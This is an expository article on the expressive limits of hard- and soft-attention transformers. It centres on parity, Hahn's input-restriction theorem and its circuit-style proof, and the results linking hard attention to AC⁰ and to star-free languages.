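# Hard and soft attention in transformers: parity, ignored inputs and the shrinking influence of single symbols

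## What are hard and soft attention, and why are they tested on parity?

A transformer is a neural network that represents each symbol of an input sequence as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors over a fixed number of layers. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and nearly all of today's large language models use it. Information passes from one position to another only through attention, which combines the vectors at different positions. Deployed models use soft attention, which takes a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. Theorists also study hard attention, which takes only the vector at the highest-scoring position.

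Both kinds of attention have limitations on long inputs. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that fixing a small share of the symbols can make a hard-attention transformer ignore almost all the others. With soft attention, assuming the network's other parts are smooth enough, changing one symbol changes the output by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the input length. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, is a natural test of these limitations because flipping any bit changes the answer.

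### Inside one layer

The input is a string of n symbols from a finite alphabet. The model looks up a vector for each symbol and adds a positional encoding, a second vector that depends on the symbol's position. Without positional information, unrestricted attention would ignore the order of the symbols. The original transformer built its positional encodings from sine and cosine waves. Theoretical papers allow others, such as the position i itself or the fraction i/n, and the choice matters a good deal for parity.

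Three linear maps then turn the vector at each position i into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The attention score of position i for position j is a scaled dot product of query and key, where d is the length of those two vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A weighting function converts the scores $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{in}$ into nonnegative weights $\alpha_{i1}, \dots, \alpha_{in}$ that sum to one. The result at position $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own linear maps. Models that generate text also apply a mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity so that position $i$ can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

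Everything else in the layer happens at one position at a time. A skip connection adds the attention result to the vector that was already there, so the layer amends the old vector and does not replace it. A small feedforward network follows, with a skip connection of its own:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a fixed variance. In the original design it comes after each skip connection; most current models put it before the attention and feedforward steps. Leaving out two learned constants, its formula is

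$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \varepsilon}}$$

with mean and variance taken over the entries of the one vector. The constant ε prevents division by zero. It was absent from the original definition, as Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, point out, but every implementation they know of adds it. This looks like a programmer's detail and isn't one. Take the vector (δ, −δ) for some tiny positive δ. With ε = 0, layer normalisation returns (1, −1) however small δ was. With ε = 0.00001 and δ = 0.0001 it returns roughly (0.03, −0.03). So ε decides whether the network can blow a vanishing difference back up to full size, and several apparent contradictions in the literature on parity come down to it.

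To use a transformer as a classifier, one maps the final vector at an agreed position (usually the last) linearly to a single number, then converts that number into a probability between 0 and 1. The transformer accepts the string if the probability exceeds ½. The same parameters must work for every string length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare this to a finite automaton, which also handles strings of any length. The theory sets no maximum length, although real models have one, because a cap would make every set of strings finite and leave little to distinguish, as Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) observe in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*.

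### Three ways to turn scores into weights

Hard and soft attention differ only in the weighting function. Write $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the scores at one position and M for the set of positions that share the highest score. Soft attention uses the softmax function:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \cdots + e^{s_n}}$$

Unique hard attention puts the whole weight on one member of M, usually the leftmost:

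$$\alpha_j = 1 \text{ if } j = \min M, \quad \alpha_j = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Average hard attention splits the weight evenly over M:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{|M|} \text{ if } j \in M, \quad \alpha_j = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose the input is 1001, each value is the bit itself, and the scores are 2, 0, 2 and 1, so positions 1 and 3 tie for the highest score. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 18.50.

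| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (bit) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Score | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Soft | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Unique hard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average hard | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under unique hard attention, the result here depends on the tie rule, and would be 0 if ties went to the right. Under soft attention, even the worst-scoring position has a weight above zero as long as the scores are finite. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) treat this as the basic obstacle to making soft attention imitate the hard kinds.

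Scaling up the scores brings soft attention closer to hard attention. Multiplying all four scores by ten makes the soft weights almost exactly 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, with about 0.00002 left at position 4. The limit is average hard attention rather than unique hard attention, because scaling never breaks a tie. Selecting a single position requires adding a small bonus that depends on position.

Papers abbreviate the three kinds as SMAT, UHAT and AHAT. Older papers use "hard attention" for either UHAT or AHAT, so results that look contradictory may concern different models. From here on, "hard attention" alone means the unique kind.

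### Parity and its neighbours

PARITY is the task of deciding whether a bit string has an odd number of 1s. Hahn's version accepts strings with an even number instead, but it is equally hard, since swapping "yes" and "no" converts one version into the other. FIRST is the task of identifying the first bit, and MAJORITY is the task of deciding whether more than half of the bits are 1. The Dyck languages, which serve as the simplest model of nested structure, consist of correctly bracketed strings. 1DYCK has one type of bracket and 2DYCK has two. For example, ([]) belongs to 2DYCK, but ([)] does not.

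The three bit tasks differ in how much the answer depends on each bit, which sensitivity measures. The sensitivity of a task at a given string is the number of bits that change the correct answer when flipped on their own. At 110, PARITY has sensitivity 3 because flipping any bit changes the answer. MAJORITY has sensitivity 2 because flipping either 1 leaves a single 1 and changes the answer, but flipping the 0 does not. FIRST has sensitivity 1.

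A function's average sensitivity is the mean of its sensitivity over all strings of a given length. With three bits, MAJORITY has sensitivity 0 at 000 and 111 and 2 at the other six strings, so its average is 12/8 = 1.5. PARITY averages 3 and FIRST averages 1.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, list the average sensitivity as n for PARITY, order √n for MAJORITY and 1 for FIRST, so the gaps between them widen as n grows. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, explain the value for MAJORITY. A single flip can change the result only when the vote is nearly balanced. Roughly 1/√n of all strings are that close, and each has a sensitivity of order n, so the average is of order √n. At n = 101 the average is about 8, although a string with 51 ones has sensitivity 51 and a string with 60 ones has sensitivity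 0. PARITY has sensitivity 101 on every string of that length, the highest possible for any yes-or-no function of 101 bits.

Parity is easy for some other kinds of machine. An automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", solves it by starting in "even", switching at every 1 and staying put at every 0. On 1011 it passes through odd, odd, even and odd, and accepts. It reads from left to right, carries one bit of memory and takes one step per symbol. Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent neural networks, which also process their input in order, learn PARITY easily and generalize to longer strings than those in training.

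A transformer has no such running state within a single pass. It processes all positions in parallel, and its number of layers stays the same however long the string is. If every attention score is equal, soft attention returns the fraction of 1s, k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the length of the string. To compute MAJORITY, the network then only has to compare this fraction with ½. For PARITY, it has to distinguish k/n from (k+1)/n for every k, and the gap between them, 1/n, shrinks as n grows. The difficulty for a hard-attention head is instead that it returns the vector of only one position.

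Furst and colleagues proved in 1984 that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute PARITY if their depth stays constant and their size grows only polynomially. Transformers also have constant depth, which gave theorists another reason to test them on parity early.

### Why study an attention that nobody deploys?

Kolaitis and Sengupta list soft attention as the only one of the three in wide practical use. Hard attention is studied partly for convenience. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) attributes its popularity to the exponentials in the softmax, which make soft attention awkward to analyse. With hard attention, all that matters is which score is highest, so proofs can proceed by counting. Hahn's impossibility proof for hard attention makes no assumption about the size of the parameters or the form of the feedforward step, and does not require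 the internal representations to be vectors.

The case also rests on evidence that trained heads often concentrate on a few positions. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Specialised heads were removed last, and Hahn cites the study as evidence that the most important heads clearly focus on a few positions.

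Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, counted how many positions each attention head used in small language models. They first scaled up the parameters until soft attention had in effect become average hard attention, which barely changed the direction of the models' internal vectors. The counts clustered around two values: one position, and about 41, which for those inputs meant an even average over everything the mask allowed. This supports average hard attention at least as well as unique hard attention, though the larger pretrained models in the same study were less close to their hard counterparts.

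Attention maps with a few bright spots can also be misleading. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, show that when the scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the number of conspicuously large weights grows only like log n, but collecting 90% of the total weight takes about 61% of all positions. Even when the weight is concentrated, it may be on a token of no interest. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in Llama 405B, a large language model, almost 80% of the attention on a typical prompt goes to the marker that opens the text. They also describe a head in another model, Gemma 7B, that behaves much more like hard attention. It responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker.

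*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) also argues that hard attention is more realistic than soft attention in this respect, because hard attention cannot compute parity and trained transformers do not learn it. The argument is suggestive but weak, because no parameter setting computes parity with hard attention, while one exists for soft attention but training does not find it.

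### Right answers, confident answers, learned answers

"Can a transformer do parity?" can mean three different questions. The first is about expressivity, or whether any setting of the parameters gives the right answer on every string of every length. By this standard, a probability of 0.5001 for the right answer is as good as 0.99. The second is about confidence, or how far the output is from the decision threshold. This is usually measured by cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low probability on the right answer. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 bits, and a coin toss gives 1 bit. The third is about trainability, or whether gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss on examples, finds a setting that works.

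A model can answer MAJORITY correctly with a probability barely above ½. Suppose one soft-attention head averages the bits and the model then subtracts ½. On a string with 51 ones out of 101, the result is about 0.005, which the output step turns into a probability of 0.501 for the correct answer. The cross-entropy loss is 0.996 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. With 501 ones out of 1,001, the probability falls to 0.5001. Multiplying the result by a large constant before the output step raises the probability in both cases, but on a long enough string with a one-bit majority it is again close to ½.

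Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that decides PARITY with perfect accuracy at every length. Its cross-entropy approaches 1 bit as the strings get longer, though adding layer normalisation with ε = 0 let them bring it arbitrarily close to zero. But when they tried to train a transformer on PARITY, it did not learn the task. Even on FIRST, where the answer depends on a single position, their trained transformers could have difficulty with strings longer than those in training.

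## Why must a hard-attention transformer ignore part of its input?

Suppose a transformer with one layer and one attention head reads a string of 1,000 bits. If a 1 always scores above a 0, whatever its position, and ties go to the left, the head returns the vector of the leftmost 1, which could be anywhere in the string.

If the first bit is fixed to 1 and the other 999 are left free, the head reads position 1 on every remaining string. The classifier uses only the vector at position 1,000, which combines the head's result, now a constant, with that position's own vector, carried over by the skip connection. So bit 1,000 is the only free bit that can still affect the output. On PARITY, this model gives the wrong answer for exactly half of the strings that start with 1, because flipping bit 2 always changes the right answer and never changes the output.

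In other heads, the query may depend on the bit at its own position, so that position 1,000 attends to a 1 if its own bit is 1 and to a 0 if its own bit is 0. Fixing the first two bits to 1 and 0 covers both cases. With more layers, later layers can read the head's result at any position, and each of the 1,000 positions may rank the input in a different order. Fixing a separate bit for each position could use up the whole string. Hahn proved that, for any fixed number of layers and heads, fixing a small share of the symbols is always enough if the input is sufficiently long.

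Each head returns the vector of a single position, but the entire input determines which one. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this means that PARITY's dependence on every position is not enough to prove that hard attention cannot compute it. The AND of n bits is 1 only if every bit is 1, so any bit can matter, yet a single head can compute it by attending to a 0 if there is one. A proof for PARITY therefore has to account for everything that the choice of position can convey.

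### The theorem

An input restriction fixes some symbols in advance and leaves the rest free. Formally, it is a map $\rho_n$ for each length n that assigns 0, 1 or * to every position, where * marks a free one. Hahn's Theorem 1 concerns any hard-attention transformer and any fraction C strictly between 0 and 1. There is then a restriction and an integer c such that, for all sufficiently large n,

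$$|\{i \le n : \rho_n(i) = *\}| \ge Cn$$

and the output on the restricted strings depends on at most c symbols. The number c does not grow with n. Suppose that C is 0.99 and c turns out to be 5,000. On a string of a million bits, at least 985,000 free bits then have no effect on the output. On a billion bits, the figure is at least 989,995,000.

One chooses which symbols to fix after inspecting the transformer, so the restriction is specific to that model. Amiri and colleagues note that, once C is chosen, the constant c depends only on the number of layers, the number of heads and the size of the alphabet.

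### Removing a layer

The proof removes the layers one at a time, starting from the bottom. Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends on one input symbol. Suppose that, after a few symbols are fixed, each vector the first layer produces depends on at most c symbols. We can then drop the first layer's attention, compute each vector directly from those symbols, and treat the second layer as the new first layer. Hahn calls a transformer whose starting vectors each depend on at most c symbols a c-transformer, so an ordinary transformer is a 1-transformer.

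The Depth Reduction Lemma describes one such removal. Start with a c-transformer that has L layers and H heads per layer, and a restriction that leaves at least Cn bits free. For any C′ below C, one can fix further bits so that at least C′n stay free and a model with L − 1 layers computes the same function. Each starting vector of the new model depends on at most

$$c\,(2^c k H + 1)$$

bits, where k is a constant that does not depend on n.

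The formula comes from counting what a head can still read. For one head at one position, and one possible value of the starting vector there (which determines the query), each position j has a highest score it could get over all ways of filling in the free bits it depends on. Ranking the positions by this score gives a list of candidates. If the fixed bits force one of the first k candidates to attain its highest score, the head never reads anything ranked below that candidate, so it can read only those k. (Where candidates share bits, Hahn picks the k so that each has at least one bit that feeds none of the others.) The starting vector has at most $2^c$ values, so each head has up to $2^c$ ranked lists of k candidates, and each candidate depends on c bits. The "+ 1" covers the c bits that arrive through the skip connection.

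Hahn still has to make sure that every list contains a candidate forced to its top score, without fixing many bits, and does this in three stages.

He begins by limiting how many starting vectors each bit feeds. Each of the n vectors depends on at most c bits, so there are at most cn connections between bits and vectors. With n = 1,000 and c = 3, there are at most 3,000 connections, so fewer than 50 bits can have more than 60 each. He fixes those few bits to arbitrary values. In the original transformer each bit feeds only its own vector, so this stage is needed only after one layer has been removed.

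Hahn next deals with the bits that attract many heads. Suppose one starting vector is a candidate for more than $2^c kH$ heads whose lists are not yet all settled. The vector can take at most $2^c$ values, and for each list, one of these values scores highest. By the pigeonhole principle, the same value scores highest for more than $kH$ lists. Fixing the $c$ bits that determine the vector to produce that value settles all of these lists at once. There are at most $2^c Hn$ lists, so Hahn needs at most $2^c n/k$ repetitions of this step, which fix at most $c\,2^c n/k$ bits. For $c = 1$ and $k = 300$, this is less than 0.7% of the input.

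The third stage fixes each remaining bit at random with probability q, setting it to 0 or 1 with equal chance. A candidate that depends on c bits then attains its top score with probability at least $(q/2)^c$. In an ordinary transformer with one head per layer, with q = 10% and k = 300, a single candidate misses its top score with probability at most $1 - q/2 = 0.95$, and all 300 candidates on a list miss with probability at most $0.95^{300}$, about 2 in 10 million. With a 0-or-1 query bit at each position, there are 2n lists. At n = 1,000, the expected number of lists that fail this way is about 0.0004, so almost any random choice works. At n = 1 billion, it is about 400. Letting k grow with log n would remove these failures, but the number of bits that each vector depends on would then also grow with n, and the theorem requires that number to be constant.

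The Lovász Local Lemma solves this problem. In its simplest form it concerns a collection of bad events, each with probability at most p and each independent of all but d others. If

$$e \cdot p \cdot (d+1) \le 1$$

with e ≈ 2.718, then there is a positive probability that none of the events happens, however many there are. Here a bad event is a list on which every candidate misses. Two lists can affect each other only if they share a bit, and after the pigeonhole stage no bit is a candidate for more than 600 unsettled heads in the example. A list has 300 bits, each shared with at most 600 heads, and each head has two lists. That gives d ≤ 360,000, and the left-hand side is about 0.2. In general d grows like k² while p falls exponentially in k, so a large enough k always satisfies the condition. Hahn uses a more general version of the lemma, because he must also exclude the event that the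 random stage fixes too many bits.

The lemma guarantees a probability above zero, however small, so a suitable restriction exists. In the example, each vector after the first layer then depends on at most 601 bits. The same argument applies to the second layer with c = 601, and to each later layer in turn until no attention layers remain. The share of the input fixed in each round can be made as small as we like. With two layers and C = 0.9, for instance, each round can fix about 5% of the bits that were still free.

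Hahn stated the lemma for the final output. Amiri and colleagues point out that his proof also shows that, under the same restriction, every vector in every layer depends on only a bounded number of input symbols. They use this stronger form to bound how many intermediate steps a model must write out.

### The debt to circuit theory

*Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Furst, Saxe and Sipser, 1984) introduced the idea of fixing inputs to remove layers. It supposes that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits for parity exist, and takes the smallest depth at which they do. A random restriction leaves each input free with probability 1/√n and sets the others to 0 or 1. An OR gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 1, which settles its value, and a gate with few inputs keeps only a bounded number of free ones. After a second restriction, each AND of ORs at the bottom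 also depends on a bounded number of inputs. It can then be rewritten as an OR of ANDs and merged with the ORs above, which makes the circuit one level shallower. Fixing some inputs of parity leaves parity or its negation on the others, so the shallower circuits still compute parity, which contradicts the choice of the smallest depth.

According to *A Switching Lemma Primer* (Beame, 1994), all such "switching lemmas" work by fixing some variables to reduce the circuit's depth by one. The restriction has to simplify the circuit a great deal but the function very little. Parity is an ideal target because a restriction can simplify it only by shortening it. The argument is now standard enough that *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) puts a switching lemma into a form a computer can check.

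Hahn kept this plan but needed a different way to find the restriction, because the circuit proofs did not seem to him to extend to networks with real-valued activations. A single 1 fixes the output of an OR gate, but a high-scoring symbol does not fix the output of an attention head, since another position may score higher, and the vector the head returns is not limited to 0 or 1. Ranking the positions by their best possible score avoids both difficulties. The proof then does not depend on the size of the scores, and all it uses about a vector is the number of input bits that determine it.

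The two methods also differ in how much of the input they leave free. Of a million input bits, one round of the circuit restriction leaves about a thousand free, while Hahn's method can leave any fixed share below 100%. The proof for brackets needs that much of the input free, but the proof for PARITY does not, because a single ignored bit is enough to cause an error.

### Failures on parity and brackets

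For any C, if n is large enough that Cn exceeds c, the theorem implies that at least one free bit of a PARITY input has no effect on the model's output. Flipping that bit changes the correct answer, so the model is wrong on exactly one of every two strings that differ only in that bit, and therefore on exactly half of the restricted strings.

Hahn's theorem shows that no hard-attention transformer computes PARITY on all long strings, but it does not by itself show that the model fails on a typical one. The proof finds failures only among strings that match the bits fixed by the restriction. If the restriction fixes 1% of a 1,000-bit string, only one string in 1,024 matches all ten fixed bits. At 10,000 bits the share is one in $2^{100}$. The Local Lemma guarantees only that a suitable restriction exists, whereas a claim about typical strings needs restrictions that usually work. *Average-Case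 Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) therefore adapts the random restrictions used for circuits to models whose heads read the k highest-scoring positions. Its "Top-k Switching Lemma" applies to an ordered list of conditions, each on a few bits. After a random restriction, the first k conditions that hold can be found by checking a few bits one at a time.

A string of brackets that starts with a closing bracket is incorrect, so if the restriction fixed the first symbol to ")", the model could ignore everything else and still be right. Hahn therefore fixes the opening 20% of the string to "(" and the closing 20% to ")" before capturing the attention heads, which fixes at most another 10%. For a string of 1,000 brackets, this leaves at least 500 free positions in the middle. The 200 opening brackets at the start are enough that the free positions can always be filled in to make the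 whole string correct, whatever the other 100 fixed brackets are. Flipping a free bracket that the model ignores then leaves 501 brackets of one kind and 499 of the other, which makes the string incorrect without changing the output. No hard-attention transformer can therefore recognise 1DYCK at every length. The same holds for 2DYCK, because the two tasks are identical on strings with only round brackets.

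This proof requires the nesting to get deeper as the string gets longer. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) adapts the argument to brackets nested at most two deep, but obtains a weaker limit. Hard attention fails on these brackets if the precision of its encodings grows more slowly than log n, whereas Hahn's result holds at any precision.

The reason hard-attention transformers cannot recognize MAJORITY is simpler. Fixing 10% of the bits captures the heads, and then fixing the c bits that still matter makes the output constant. The remaining bits can still make the 1s a small minority or a large majority, so the output must be wrong in one of those cases. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention*, apply this argument to an easier task called approximate majority. The model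 must accept every string with at least two-thirds 1s and reject every string with at most one-third, and a family of circuits determines what happens in between. Constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can do this, but a hard-attention transformer cannot. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, later rederived the failures on PARITY and brackets by converting hard-attention transformers into such circuits. Theorem 1 still has some independent value, because that conversion alone cannot rule out approximate majority.

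### Why 1* and aⁿbⁿ escape

The language 1* consists of the strings that contain no 0. It needs a two-state automaton, as PARITY does, and its sensitivity on the string 111…1 of length n is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Yet one attention head is enough to recognize it. The head attends to a 0 if there is one, and the model then rejects the string.

Theorem 1 also applies to this transformer, but the transformer can still recognize the language. Fixing one bit to 0 makes the head attend to that bit and ignore the others. The 0 also puts the string outside the language whatever the other bits are, so the transformer doesn't need them to answer correctly.

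A hard-attention transformer can recognize the language aⁿbⁿ, in which n copies of a precede n copies of b, in a similar way, although no finite automaton can. In Hahn's construction, one head attends to the last position, which reveals the length of the string. A later head uses the length to attend to any b in the first half or any a in the second half. The model rejects the string if there is one, so a single misplaced symbol is again enough to determine the answer. On abab, for example, the later head attends to the b at position 2.

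A hard-attention transformer cannot do a task if fixing some constant share of the symbols can never settle the answer. This is the obstacle, rather than a need for memory or the fact that every symbol can matter. Settling PARITY requires fixing all n bits, and settling MAJORITY requires fixing about half, but a single symbol can settle 1* or aⁿbⁿ. Bracket matching belongs with PARITY only after the symbols at both ends are fixed.

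### Which models, and how long an input?

The proof uses only the ranking of the scores and the number of input symbols each vector depends on, so it needs no assumptions about the feedforward step or the size of the parameters, and it holds even for numbers of unlimited precision. Amiri and colleagues note that layer normalisation changes nothing, because it acts at one position at a time. This includes the version with ε = 0, which lets soft attention amplify small differences to full size. Positional encodings do not help either, since they do not depend on the symbols. According to Hahn, the result also holds when ties are broken at random.

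Amiri and colleagues also extend the lemma to causal masks, which positional encodings can imitate by giving later positions extremely low scores. Their version holds for any finite alphabet Σ, with $|\Sigma|^c$ in place of $2^c$. It also allows a different transformer for each input length, with wider vectors for longer strings, as long as the number of layers and heads stays bounded.

The result fails without that condition. If the last position has n heads, each head can read one bit and the feedforward step can compute the parity. One head per layer also works if the depth grows. In the first layer, each position reads its left neighbour and stores the parity of the two bits. In the next layer it reads the result from two places back, then from four places back, and so on. Ten layers handle 1,024 bits, and each further layer doubles the length. Hahn notes more generally that, for any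 maximum length, some transformer is perfectly accurate on inputs up to that length. He adds that his results are not necessarily conclusive evidence of limits in practical systems.

The proof also doesn't give a useful estimate of the length at which a given model must fail. In the example with one head per layer, vectors depended on at most 601 bits after the first removal. Putting c = 601 into the formula for the second gives more than $10^{180}$ bits, far more than any physical input could contain, and every further layer adds another exponential. The argument by Furst and colleagues for circuits is similarly limited. It shows only that the depth of polynomial-size parity circuits must grow at least in proportion to log\* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1. With base-2 logarithms, log\* n is only 5 at n = $2^{65{,}536}$. These extreme numbers come from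 the method of proof, and actual models can fail at much shorter lengths. The one-layer transformer at the start of this section gets PARITY wrong on strings of three bits.

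## What can hard attention still compute?

A hard-attention transformer with two layers and one head can recognise palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. In a construction by Hao and colleagues, each position first attends to its mirror image and records whether the two symbols match. An end marker then attends to the leftmost mismatch, if there is one. On abcca, positions 2 and 4 hold b and c, so the model rejects the string. No finite automaton can recognise palindromes or aⁿbⁿ, so automata are a poor guide to what hard attention can do, and circuits and logic are better ones.

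### From attention to shallow circuits

Hao and colleagues converted hard-attention transformers into circuits to prove that these transformers recognise only languages in AC⁰. A language is in AC⁰ if constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can recognise it, with a separate circuit for each input length and any number of inputs per AND or OR gate. AC⁰ contains neither PARITY nor MAJORITY.

The proof relies on each position needing to store only a small amount of information. At the start, position i records its symbol, i and n. In each layer, it appends a copy of the record that each head retrieves. This loses no information, because the record determines the vector that the original model would have at that position. With 1,000 positions, two symbols and an end marker, a record takes 22 bits. With one head per layer, it grows to 44 bits after the first layer and 88 after the second. In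 general, a record takes a constant times log n bits. Only the order of the attention scores matters, so each score can be replaced by its rank, which needs at most twice as many bits as a record.

A function of $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs. A circuit of polynomial size can therefore compute it by brute force, with one AND gate for each input that gives a 1 and an OR gate on top. Circuits of this kind compute the scores. For a head at position i, further gates then find the record to copy:

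1. For every pair of positions j and j′, a small circuit checks whether j scores at least as high as j′.
2. For each j, an AND gate combines these checks and outputs 1 if j has the top score.
3. Another AND gate rules out j if an earlier position also has the top score, which leaves only the leftmost.
4. AND gates block every record except the chosen one, and OR gates pass its bits on to position i.

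Each layer of the transformer adds a fixed number of levels to the circuit, so the depth does not grow with n.

AC⁰ is only an upper bound on what hard attention can compute, since it contains a version of approximate majority that hard attention cannot. An exact description requires a more specific model.

### Star-free languages

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* gives an exact description of the languages recognized by hard-attention transformers without positional encodings. These models use strict future masking, so each position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself. When several positions tie for the highest attention score, the model attends to the rightmost one.

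A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols, the empty string and the empty set using union, concatenation and complement. The language (ab)\*, repetitions of ab, is star-free even though it is written with a star, because it contains exactly the strings that do not start with b, do not end with a, and have no aa or bb anywhere. The language (aa)\*, the strings of a's with even length, is not star-free, and neither is PARITY. PARITY's minimal automaton switches between two states with each 1, whereas the minimal automaton of a star-free language never keeps cycling through different states when the same string is repeated.

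The same languages are definable in first-order logic with order. Its formulas combine "for all" and "there is" with conditions on which symbol is at a position and which of two positions comes first. For example, one formula expresses "some a has no b after it". Linear temporal logic also defines these languages, but evaluates each formula at one position at a time, as a transformer does. Its main operator is "since". The formula "φ since ψ" is true at position i if ψ is true at some earlier position and φ is true everywhere in between.

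One attention step can compute "φ since ψ". Position i attends to the nearest earlier position where ψ is true or φ is false. If ψ is true there, the formula holds at i. If not, φ has failed more recently than ψ was last true, so the formula is false. It is also false if no such position exists.

Take the strings that end in a #, any number of a's, another #, any number of b's and a final #. The formula is "# and (b since (# and (a since #)))", which needs two attention steps. On #aa#b# they work as follows:

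| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | # | a | a | # | b | # |
| Step 1: a since # | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Symbol is # and step 1 gives 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2: b since a position marked in the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Symbol is # and step 2 gives 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 1 at the last position means the model accepts. In #ab#b#, the nearest non-a symbol before position 4 is the b at position 3, so position 4 gets no mark and the model rejects the string.

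A transformer can be converted back into a formula because its vectors can take only finitely many values. Without positional encodings, each symbol has one starting vector. If a layer with one head receives m different vectors, it can produce at most m(m + 1), because each position combines its own vector with one other or with none. A formula can then identify the positions that have a given vector.

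Nested uses of "since" correspond to layers, so a known result about the logic shows that adding a layer always increases what a model can recognise. For example, a model with k layers can recognise the strings of a's, b's and c's that contain k a's in a row once the c's are deleted, but a model with k − 1 layers cannot, however many heads it has.

### Brackets of limited depth

Hard attention cannot recognise 2DYCK, but *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* shows that it can if nesting depth has a fixed limit D. The paper argues that this bounded version is the better model of human language, where clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep. The construction has D + 1 layers. Each layer matches and removes the innermost remaining brackets, which makes the next pair outwards adjacent. On ([]()), the first layer removes []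 and the inner (), and the second matches the outer pair.

Hahn's proof fixes a long run of opening brackets, so it does not apply when nesting depth is limited. With a limit of two, three opening brackets in a row already make the string invalid, whatever the other symbols are.

The work on star-free languages gives a program that checks, without positional encodings, whether brackets of one type are balanced and nested at most two deep. It marks every "(" directly followed by ")", along with that ")". Each remaining "(" must then have a ")" as the next unmarked bracket, and each remaining ")" must have a "(" as the previous one. On ((())), the program marks the innermost pair. The first bracket then fails the test because the next unmarked bracket is another "(", so the program correctly rejects the string, which is nested three deep.

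This program disproves the claim, mentioned earlier, that hard attention needs precision of order log n even for brackets nested two deep. A co-author has since acknowledged that a lemma in the claim's proof is false.

### Masks, ties and positional encodings

Small changes to the model with strict masking and rightmost ties alter the class of languages it recognises:

| Change | Languages recognised | Example |
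|---|---|---|
| None | Star-free | (ab)\* |
| Positions may attend to themselves | Star-free languages that ignore immediate repetitions | Loses (ab)\* |
| Ties go to the left | Those definable with "at some earlier position" as the only temporal operator | Loses (ab)\* |
| Periodic positional encodings | Regular languages in AC⁰ | Gains (aa)\* |
| Any positional encodings with finitely many values | First-order logic with order and arbitrary yes-or-no facts about single positions | Gains #aᵐ#bᵐ# |

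Deployed models normally let a position attend to itself. A hard-attention model that does this and has no positional encodings cannot distinguish one copy of a symbol from several in a row, so it cannot tell ab from aab.

Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unique Hard Attention* that a future-masked model is strictly weaker if it breaks ties to the left rather than the right. Rightmost attention can imitate leftmost attention in two steps. To find the leftmost *a*, one head marks every position with an *a* before it, and a second attends to the only unmarked *a*. Leftmost attention cannot imitate rightmost attention, which reads the previous symbol when all scores are equal. For leftmost attention to do this, position 1 would have to score high so that position 2 could read it, but position 3 would then also attend to position 1 instead of position 2.

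Leftmost models correspond to automata that never return to a state they have left. Such an automaton can identify the first bit of a string, because it changes state once and then stays there, but not the last bit, because each new bit may require it to return to an earlier state. Jerad and colleagues suggest that this explains why trained transformers have difficulty retrieving the most recently written value from a sequence of read and write instructions. It may also explain why positional encodings that favour recent tokens help.

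Positional encodings made of sine and cosine waves with rational frequencies repeat after a fixed number of positions. They can tell a model whether a position is even, which is all the positional information it needs to recognize (aa)\*. Encodings with finitely many values can also mark the middle of the string, which lets a model recognize strings of the form #aᵐ#bᵐ#, with equal numbers of a's and b's.

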